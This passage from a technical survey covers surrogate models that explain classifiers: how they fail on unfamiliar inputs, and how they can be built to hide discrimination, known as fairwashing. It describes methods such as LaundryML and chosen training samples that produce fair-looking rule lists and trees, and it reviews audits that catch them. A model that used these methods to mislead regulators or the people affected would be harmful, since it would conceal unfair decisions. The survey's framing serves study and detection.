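| New | (−0.5, −0.1) | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| New | (0.5, 0.1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| New | (0.5, −0.1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

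On the familiar inputs, $z_2$ accounts for only 0.1% of the variance of the latents. A surrogate that drops it assigns all the same classes, and CKA stays at almost exactly 1. On the new inputs, the same surrogate gets two of the four classes wrong. CKA is still 0.999 there, so computing it on the new inputs would not reveal the problem. Comparing the two models' scores works better, since their squared correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

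Trained networks represent some features much more weakly than others that they use just as reliably. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two independent properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both perfectly on new data, yet in the layer just before the read-out, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The main directions of variation therefore clustered clearly by the easy property and hardly at all by the hard one. When the researchers compared networks by the similarities between their latents, the network that computed both properties looked very much like one that computed only the easy property. A surrogate that had learned only half of what its target does could likewise score high on this kind of comparison.

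This is partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned first account for more of the variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard property first, the difference shrank. Features that are rare in the training data also tend to be weakly represented, which is a concern when explaining a classifier's behaviour on rare cases.

A surrogate can fail on new inputs even if they don't change the activations along the weak directions. In the table, the new inputs differ from the familiar ones only in $z_1$, and the surrogate fails because $z_1$ has become too small to outweigh $z_2$, which is no larger than before. This account is therefore compatible with the results of *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which measured how distracting backgrounds change the activations of networks that learn to act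 from images. Most of the change was in directions along which activations already varied a lot in training, and the ten with the most variation accounted for 87.5% of the shift in the average activation.

### What a discriminator can and cannot detect

Adversarial training might handle weak directions better than regression. In the example, dropping $z_2$ adds only 0.01 to the squared error, while dropping $z_1$ would add 9. An ideal discriminator would detect the missing $z_2$ at once, because the target's $z_2$ is never zero. A real discriminator might well miss such a small difference, though.

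The surrogate with $z_2$ reversed has the pairing problem from the four-input example, so neither a discriminator that receives only latents nor a loss on the target's answers would reveal the mistake in training. Here the surrogate also gets every new class wrong once the inputs change.

A discriminator that also receives the input would detect the reversal, but only on inputs that occur in training. If a surrogate matches its target on all of those, the adversarial loss is at its optimum regardless of what the surrogate does on other inputs. The same is true of squared error. Networks usually respond in similar ways to similar inputs, so some agreement should extend to new inputs, but the loss doesn't determine how much.

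These points are inferences from the loss functions. A direct test would distil a classifier with and without a discriminator and compare latents on several kinds of unfamiliar input. The closest evidence comes from vec2vec, whose translator almost never found the right medical record after training on Wikipedia passages.

### Distilled classifiers and missing groups

Studies of ordinary distillation have measured what happens when training omits part of the input range. Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, distilled a large image classifier into a small one using photographs of waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. The test set contained equal numbers of all four combinations, including waterbirds over land and landbirds over water.

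The two models disagreed on 828 test photographs, and 779 of those showed a combination missing from training. Since those combinations made up half of the test set, disagreement was about 16 times as common on them. The target was right on at least 93.8% of every group, but the surrogate's accuracy on its worst group was only 13%. The surrogate had evidently learned to rely on the background. Someone who used it to explain the target would wrongly conclude that the target also relied on the background, and a test on the familiar combinations would have given them little reason to doubt this.

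Popp and colleagues found a similar pattern for faces. They trained the surrogate to classify gender from photographs of young blond women and older men who were not blond. On a wider range of faces, 96% of the 2,351 disagreements came from the six groups missing from training. This figure is harder to interpret because the groups differed in size.

Their remedy is to edit real photographs with an image generator until the models disagree. For a chosen class $y$, they minimise

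$$p_S(y\mid x)^2 + \big(1 - p_T(y\mid x)\big)^2$$

which favours images that the target confidently assigns to $y$ and the surrogate doesn't. Adding such images to the training set raised the surrogate's accuracy on its worst group from 13% to 40% for birds and from 53% to 88% for faces. Like Micaelli and Storkey's generator, the method needs gradients from the target. Its results for birds also show that deliberately searching for disagreements can leave many of them in place.

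### Explanations built from features

Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model belongs to a family of explainers that learn a large set of features from a network's activations. Low reconstruction error on the training data doesn't guarantee that these features will work on other data or retain everything useful. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that a linear classifier applied to a network's original activations scored 0.998 out of 1 at recognising image classes. The best combinations of features learned by two kinds of explainer scored 0.897 and 0.752, although the linear classifier had more help from labels.

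Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose a geometric reason why such explainers get worse on new text. A network's activations are concentrated in a limited number of directions, and these directions change with the kind of text. An explainer trained on familiar text still uses the old ones. If $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the $r$ strongest directions for the new text and $\Pi_{\text{exp}}$ onto the explainer's $r$ main directions, the gap is

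$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{exp}} \rVert_F$$

The explainer's directions provably miss at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\Delta^2$ more of the activations' squared length than the best $r$ directions would, where $\gamma$ is the drop in strength from the $r$th direction to the next.

Lim and colleagues then rotated the explainer's features towards the new directions and refitted them using about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors, which took half a second for GPT-2. They then removed the 32 features that the explainer ranked as most important and measured how much the model's answer weakened. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, this measure rose from 0.74 to 0.96, so the explainer had become better at identifying what the model relied on.

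The size of the gap doesn't fully determine the measure, though. The measure fell to 0.44 with rotation alone, even though rotation closed the gap completely. Refitting alone raised it to 0.85 while leaving most of the gap. The benefit was also tiny for Llama 3.1-8B, where the measure went from 0.789 to 0.794. The method needs the target's activations on the new text, so it can't repair a surrogate for a closed model.

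### Faithful to the network, wrong about the data

A surrogate that closely matches its target may still be a poor guide to the world the target describes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained neural networks to predict numbers, then fitted a linear surrogate to each network's predictions. The fidelity score is the $R^2$ between surrogate and network, which is the share of variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate reproduces.

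For data on medical insurance costs, the fidelity was 0.92. Eshbaugh also measured how well each model predicted the actual costs.

| Model | $R^2$ with actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

The network explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in costs than the directly trained linear model. The surrogate failed to reproduce 8% of the variation in the network's predictions. These amounts are similar, so a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 can miss everything that makes the network better than a linear model. As with $z_2$, the missing part accounts for little of the variance but is important to the task.

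This explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the other linear model. If the network's predictions were perfect apart from random noise in the costs, the best linear fit to them would also be the best linear fit to the costs, and the two linear models would be the same. If all the models are fitted and scored on the same data, the difference between 0.78 and 0.67 is the share of the variation that a linear correction could remove from the network's errors. That correction would raise the network's score from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems implausibly high, so some of the difference probably comes from fitting and scoring on different samples.

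In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict house prices in California using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linear surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in that range, 0.29 for the lowest incomes, and about 0.65 again for the highest. The surrogate predicted prices clearly worse than the network in the middle range, but better than the network for the highest incomes. Fidelity was no lower there than in the middle range even though the network had become less reliable, so it would have misled a user who took it as a reason to trust the predictions.

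### Stating where a surrogate is valid

A surrogate can be useful without being faithful on every input. Friedman and colleagues' four-dimensional surrogate predicts what the target does on short strings with familiar patterns, and the bird surrogate usually matches its target when the background fits the bird. Problems arise when people apply an explanation to inputs outside the checked range.

A useful statement of that range specifies the inputs, the measure and the tolerance. For the bird classifiers, the statement might be that both models choose the same class on at least 95% of photographs in each of the four combinations of bird and background. A researcher could check this by running both models on new photographs of each combination. If the models never disagree on 300 random photographs of one combination, the researcher can be 95% confident that their true rate of disagreement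 on that combination is below about 1%.

Researchers should report results for each kind of input separately, because an overall score can hide large errors on a small share of the inputs, as Burger found near a decision boundary. The test inputs must also be possible ones, because agreement on impossible records is weak evidence of agreement on real people. When Burger created test cases by adding random noise to census records, about 73% of the cases broke a physical constraint, mostly by giving someone a negative capital gain or loss.

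For some small problems, a computer can check every input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) compares a surrogate with part of a transformer on every input in a finite set, which produces either a proof that they agree or a specific counterexample. Continuous inputs such as photographs are harder to check. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) points out that two networks rarely choose the same class throughout a large region, so it requires agreement only where one network's confidence is above a threshold. This allows guarantees over larger regions, but it excludes the uncertain cases near a decision boundary, which an explanation may need to cover.

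The range in which a target predicts reliably may also differ from the range in which an explanation of it holds. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) builds two models with identical accuracy and calibration on the certification data, but only one passes a test of its explanations. The paper therefore certifies the two ranges separately and relies on a prediction and its explanation together only where the ranges overlap.

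Users of a surrogate also need to notice when an input falls outside the range. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses reconstruction error as a warning for features learned from an image classifier's activations, and switches to the unmodified classifier when the error is too high. This can detect activations unlike those in training, but it would probably miss the failure in the two-number example, where the share of variance lost by dropping $z_2$ rises only from 0.1% to about 4% while half of the classes change. If the target is still available, it is safer to query it on the new input and a few variations, then compare its scores with the surrogate's before trusting the explanation.

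## Surrogates built to hide what a classifier does

Friedman and colleagues' surrogates would mislead a user by accident, but a surrogate can also be designed to mislead. Companies sometimes have to explain their classifiers to customers, courts or regulators, and a company whose classifier discriminates would benefit from a surrogate that makes the classifier look fair. Researchers who built such surrogates to find out how hard this is found it fairly easy, and many of their surrogates have high prediction fidelity.

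### A bail model that nobody should trust

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant before trial. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) used court records of about 32,000 defendants, with 37 features for each. They asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students unanimously ruled out race and gender. The features they most wanted were prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court.

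Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a target that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the features the students wanted. One of its rules classified African American men who didn't pay rent as risky. The target was itself a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show some students how it worked and find out what they thought of it.

To make surrogates, they adapted an algorithm that searches for short if-then rules that agree with a target's answers. They deleted every candidate rule that mentioned a prohibited feature and rewarded the algorithm for including the desired ones. Different settings produced three surrogates. They then randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the target's own rules or one surrogate, and asked each student whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

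| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Prediction fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be luck. In their written reasons, the students mostly discussed whether race and gender appeared in the rules. They trusted the model even though the instructions included a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes.

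These surrogates can leave out race and gender because other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this for an extreme case in which a permitted feature $x_1$ and a prohibited feature $x_2$ are equal for every person in the data. The target predicts "yes" when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the surrogate predicts "yes" when $x_1 \ge 0$. Their predictions always match, so the surrogate has perfect fidelity even though it misidentifies the feature behind every decision.

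The remaining six students could explore the target interactively, such as by asking for separate rules for defendants of different races. Only one trusted the target. Six people are too few to measure the benefit, but the result suggests that it matters who chooses the questions.

### Searching for a fair-looking surrogate

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting a false impression that a model is fair. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable answers. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for lists of rules that minimise

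$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where disagreement is the share of people on whom the surrogate and target differ, and $K$ is the number of rules. A larger $\beta$ favours fair-looking surrogates over faithful ones. The algorithm lists 50 candidates for each setting, and a dishonest company can pick whichever suits it.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested it on two random forests. One predicted from US census data whether a person earned over $50,000, and the other predicted whether offenders in Florida would reoffend. They chose the most faithful of the candidate surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the target.

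| Data | Target's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An automated audit tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the census target and the least important in the surrogate.

The reoffending surrogate is a poor copy that disagrees with its target on a quarter of the people. The census figure also needs a baseline, because a surrogate that gave everyone the same answer would have an unfairness of zero and still agree with the target on most people. But high fidelity does little to prevent fairwashing. Reducing a gap from 0.13 to 0.058 requires changing the answers for only 7.2% of one group. If the groups are equally large, that is 3.6% of everyone, so a surrogate could in principle reduce the gap this much with a fidelity of 96.4%.

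Explaining a single decision is even easier, because the surrogate only has to match the target for one person. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women whom the census target had placed in the lower income class. With $\beta = 0.9$, they found a rule list for each woman that also put her in that class and showed no gap between men and women among the people most similar to her.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended the tests to four datasets and several kinds of target. Its logistic regression surrogates had less than half the target's unfairness, with fidelity above 92% on census data, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit card defaults and 81% on reoffending. The credit card result is less impressive because those targets had unfairness gaps of only two or three percentage points.

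The surrogates' fidelity and apparent fairness were similar on people the company hadn't prepared for, so an auditor would be unlikely to expose a surrogate by testing it on new people. The surrogates also agreed with models they weren't built to imitate. One that agreed with a neural network on 95% of the census data agreed with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. A company could therefore replace its classifier and keep the old explanation. The fidelity score is also weak evidence about the company's particular classifier, because the surrogate fits any reasonably accurate model of the same data.

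### Keeping a rule out of a decision tree

The surrogates described so far came from algorithms designed to deceive. Wilhelm and Zweig prove that a company can also hide discrimination with an ordinary decision tree algorithm if it chooses the sample. In their example, a bank lends only to elves with high salaries, and never to ogres. A regulator requires the bank to publish a surrogate tree with a limited number of levels.

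The standard algorithm splits the sample on whichever feature leaves the purest groups. It measures impurity as

$$G = \sum_b w_b\,\big[1 - q_b^2 - (1-q_b)^2\big]$$

where $w_b$ is the share of the sample in branch $b$ and $q_b$ is the share of that branch that gets a loan. Their example has six elves and four ogres, and half of each group has a high salary. Splitting on salary gives an impurity of 0.24, because three of the five high earners get loans and none of the low earners do. Splitting on species gives 0.30, so the algorithm puts salary at the top of the tree.

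If the regulator allows only one split, the published tree approves every creature with a high salary. It agrees with the bank on eight of the ten creatures and appears to approve 50% of each group. The bank actually approves 50% of the elves and none of the ogres.

The general result concerns a bank that requires several independent conditions. Let $p_k$ be the share of the sample that meets condition $k$, and let $P$ be the product of all these shares, which is the proportion who get loans. Splitting on condition $k$ then leaves an impurity of

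$$G_k = 2P\left(1 - \frac{P}{p_k}\right)$$

This is lowest for the condition that the fewest creatures meet, so that condition goes at the top. The bank can push species further down just by using a sample with enough elves. Suppose 70% of the sample are elves and 60% meet each of three other conditions. A tree limited to three levels doesn't test species, so it wrongly approves ogres who meet the other three conditions. These ogres are only 6.5% of the sample, so the tree's fidelity is 93.5%.

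A regulator who insists on equal numbers of elves and ogres can still miss serious discrimination. Suppose the bank lends to all high earners, to no low earners, and to middle earners only if they are elves. If half of each group are middle earners and a quarter are high earners, the bank approves 75% of elves and 25% of ogres, but the tree splits on salary first.

A deep enough tree would still contain the rule. Wilhelm and Zweig also note that anyone who calculated the bank's approval rate for each group would notice at once that no ogre gets a loan. Their proof covers simple rules with independent features, and they leave more realistic classifiers to future research.

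### Why fidelity can't choose

All these deceptions exploit the fact that many surrogates reproduce a target's answers about equally well. Aïvodji and colleagues describe them as a Rashomon set, a term that comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $L(e)$ is surrogate $e$'s disagreement with the target and $e^*$ is the best surrogate, the set contains every $e$ with

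$$L(e) \le (1+\tau)\,L(e^*)$$

for some tolerance $\tau$. They propose measuring the risk of fairwashing by finding the least unfair surrogate in the set. For surrogates of a neural network, the range of unfairness was wider on the census data than on the reoffending data, where fairwashing had also been harder.

A stricter fidelity requirement leaves fewer surrogates to choose from. This limits fairwashing, because a surrogate can't hide a large gap without changing some answers. It doesn't help against the bail surrogates when two features are perfectly correlated, because a surrogate can use either feature and give the same answers. A fidelity audit can therefore limit how far a surrogate misstates who gets a favourable answer, but it can't limit how far the surrogate misstates the reasons for that answer.

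### Would matching the latents help?

The surrogate could also be required to match the target's latent representation, but only if it is itself a network, since rule lists and trees have no comparable activations. Even then, matching the latents alone does not constrain the read-out. In the bank example, both models could compute the same two latents, salary and species, but the target's read-out requires both to be favourable, while the surrogate's uses only salary. The latents would have a CKA of 1 and a squared error of zero, but the surrogate would still hide the discrimination.

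Also requiring the class scores to match removes this freedom if the latents vary in every direction of the latent space. Enough suitable inputs then fully determine a linear read-out, as in Ojha and colleagues' argument about linear classifiers. The digit classifier has 1,200 latent numbers, so this would take at least 1,201 images.

If the latents don't vary in every direction, different read-outs can produce the same scores. For example, both models could have the latent $(x_1, x_2)$ from Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, with $x_1 = x_2$ for everyone. If the target's score is $x_2$ and the surrogate's is $x_1$, all their latents and scores match, but only the target's score uses the prohibited feature, $x_2$. No discriminator could tell the models apart on such data, even if it also received the inputs.

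The models can also differ before the latent layer. A target might compute a latent from race while the surrogate computes the same value from a postcode that predicts race perfectly in the data. The latents and read-outs would be identical, but the explanation would be wrong.

Testing an input that breaks the correlation would settle both cases. With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the target outputs "no" and the surrogate outputs "yes". Matching latents is therefore most useful when the auditor can also choose the inputs and see the target's true outputs on them.

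### Readable models or outside audits

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. If an explanation agrees with a model 90% of the time, she argues, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation or the model. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

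Her main evidence that this would lose little accuracy is a three-rule model for predicting arrest. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. On the Florida data, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. COMPAS's length also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error.

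Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and an overly broad ban could discourage companies from working on useful applications. Her case is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features, and less settled for the images and text that most of the classifiers in earlier sections process.

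The three rules came from an algorithm called CORELS, which Aïvodji and colleagues modified to make LaundryML. Readability alone therefore doesn't prevent deception. Rudin's proposal helps because the readable model makes the decisions itself, so there is no separate model for it to misrepresent.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, defend surrogates as tools for outsiders examining a closed model already in use. The auditor needs only a file of past cases with the target's risk scores and the actual outcomes. The auditor trains one readable model to predict the scores and another to predict the outcomes. Each model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for pairs of features, so the auditor can subtract one model's curves from the other's to find where the target's scores depart from the actual outcomes.

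Tan and colleagues deliberately include race and gender, whereas a company with something to hide would leave them out. They first tested the method on models whose workings were partly known. A simple score for New York police stops gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. The surrogate recovered exactly these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. For a Chicago police score, the surrogate showed almost no effect from the eight features the police said they hadn't used, including race and sex.

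The method was less successful on COMPAS. The surrogate gave African Americans higher scores than the outcomes justified, but its typical error was 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and more complex surrogates did no better. Tan and colleagues also tested for missing features. If the data lack something that COMPAS uses and that helps to predict reoffending, the two readable models should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they audited. The apparent effect of race could therefore come from a missing feature that is correlated with race.

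For a new high-stakes system, Rudin's position seems stronger because it avoids the problem instead of trying to detect it. But it can't help someone a closed model has already rejected. That person needs an audit like Tan and colleagues', run by someone who doesn't benefit from a favorable result, and including a test that can show when the data are inadequate.

### Catching a manipulated explanation

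An auditor can't treat every surrogate that looks fairer than its target as evidence of dishonesty. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, a 2022 paper, prove that some difference is unavoidable. Suppose a surrogate says "yes" to a share $T$ of the people whom the target accepts and a share $F$ of those it rejects, and that both shares are the same in each group. The gaps between the groups are then related by

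$$\text{gap}_S = (T - F)\,\text{gap}_T$$

With $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.1$, an honest surrogate shows only 80% of the target's unfairness.

Deliberate fairwashing usually makes these shares differ between groups. In the bank example, the one-split tree agrees with the target on all six elves but only two of the four ogres. Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore compare the shares group by group, and in their experiments this comparison separated fairwashed surrogates from honest ones. A company that knew about the test and tried to pass it could not reduce its apparent gap below 10 percentage points. But the test would miss a surrogate that replaces a prohibited feature with a perfectly correlated one, because its answers match the target's in every group.

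More recent work also tests the reasons that explanations give. In 2019, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a discriminatory model can behave well on the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate, which makes its explanations look harmless. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) recreates this attack to test AXE, which scores lists of important features without needing the correct list. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), AXE always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. Each explanation in these tests named a single most important feature, which is much simpler than a whole surrogate.

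Deception is harder to detect when it relies on selecting among true explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that tell people what changes would have altered a decision. In one example, the explanation with the fewest changes is that a woman would get a loan if she had a higher income and a different gender. The lender would rather tell her to earn €1,000 more, get a permanent job and be a year older. That explanation lists more changes, but it ranks first if the lender measures their total size instead of counting them. Both measures are common, and both explanations are true. Hinns and colleagues found that even auditors with full access to the procedure often couldn't distinguish such choices from ordinary variation. They recommend setting the procedure in advance.

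All these checks assume that the target's answers are genuine. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates that in an audit of 400 people, split equally between two groups, a company can hide an excess gap of 0.01 by changing two answers. It proposes an audit in which the company would have to change many more answers to be confident of hiding the gap, which makes the manipulation easier to detect.

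Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor who relies on a single interface controlled by the company can't detect a compliant surrogate behind it. They add a second source that the company can't manipulate, such as the answers ordinary users receive. Matching records between the sources is imperfect, so some mismatches are innocent. If matching is right with probability $p$ and the company has altered a share $\gamma$ of its answers, the expected share of mismatches is

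$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p)$$

In the census experiment, the auditor inferred gender from names with 94.2% accuracy. An honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 checks, and one that altered a tenth of its answers would produce about 19. When 127 of the 750 queries were checks, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor must estimate $p$ independently, because a company that supplied the figure could pass off its manipulation as matching errors.

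An auditor who receives latent vectors from a company could run a similar check by applying the read-out to them and comparing the results with the answers customers received. A mismatch would expose a substituted model, but a match would not show whether the company had altered the parts of the latents the read-out discards.
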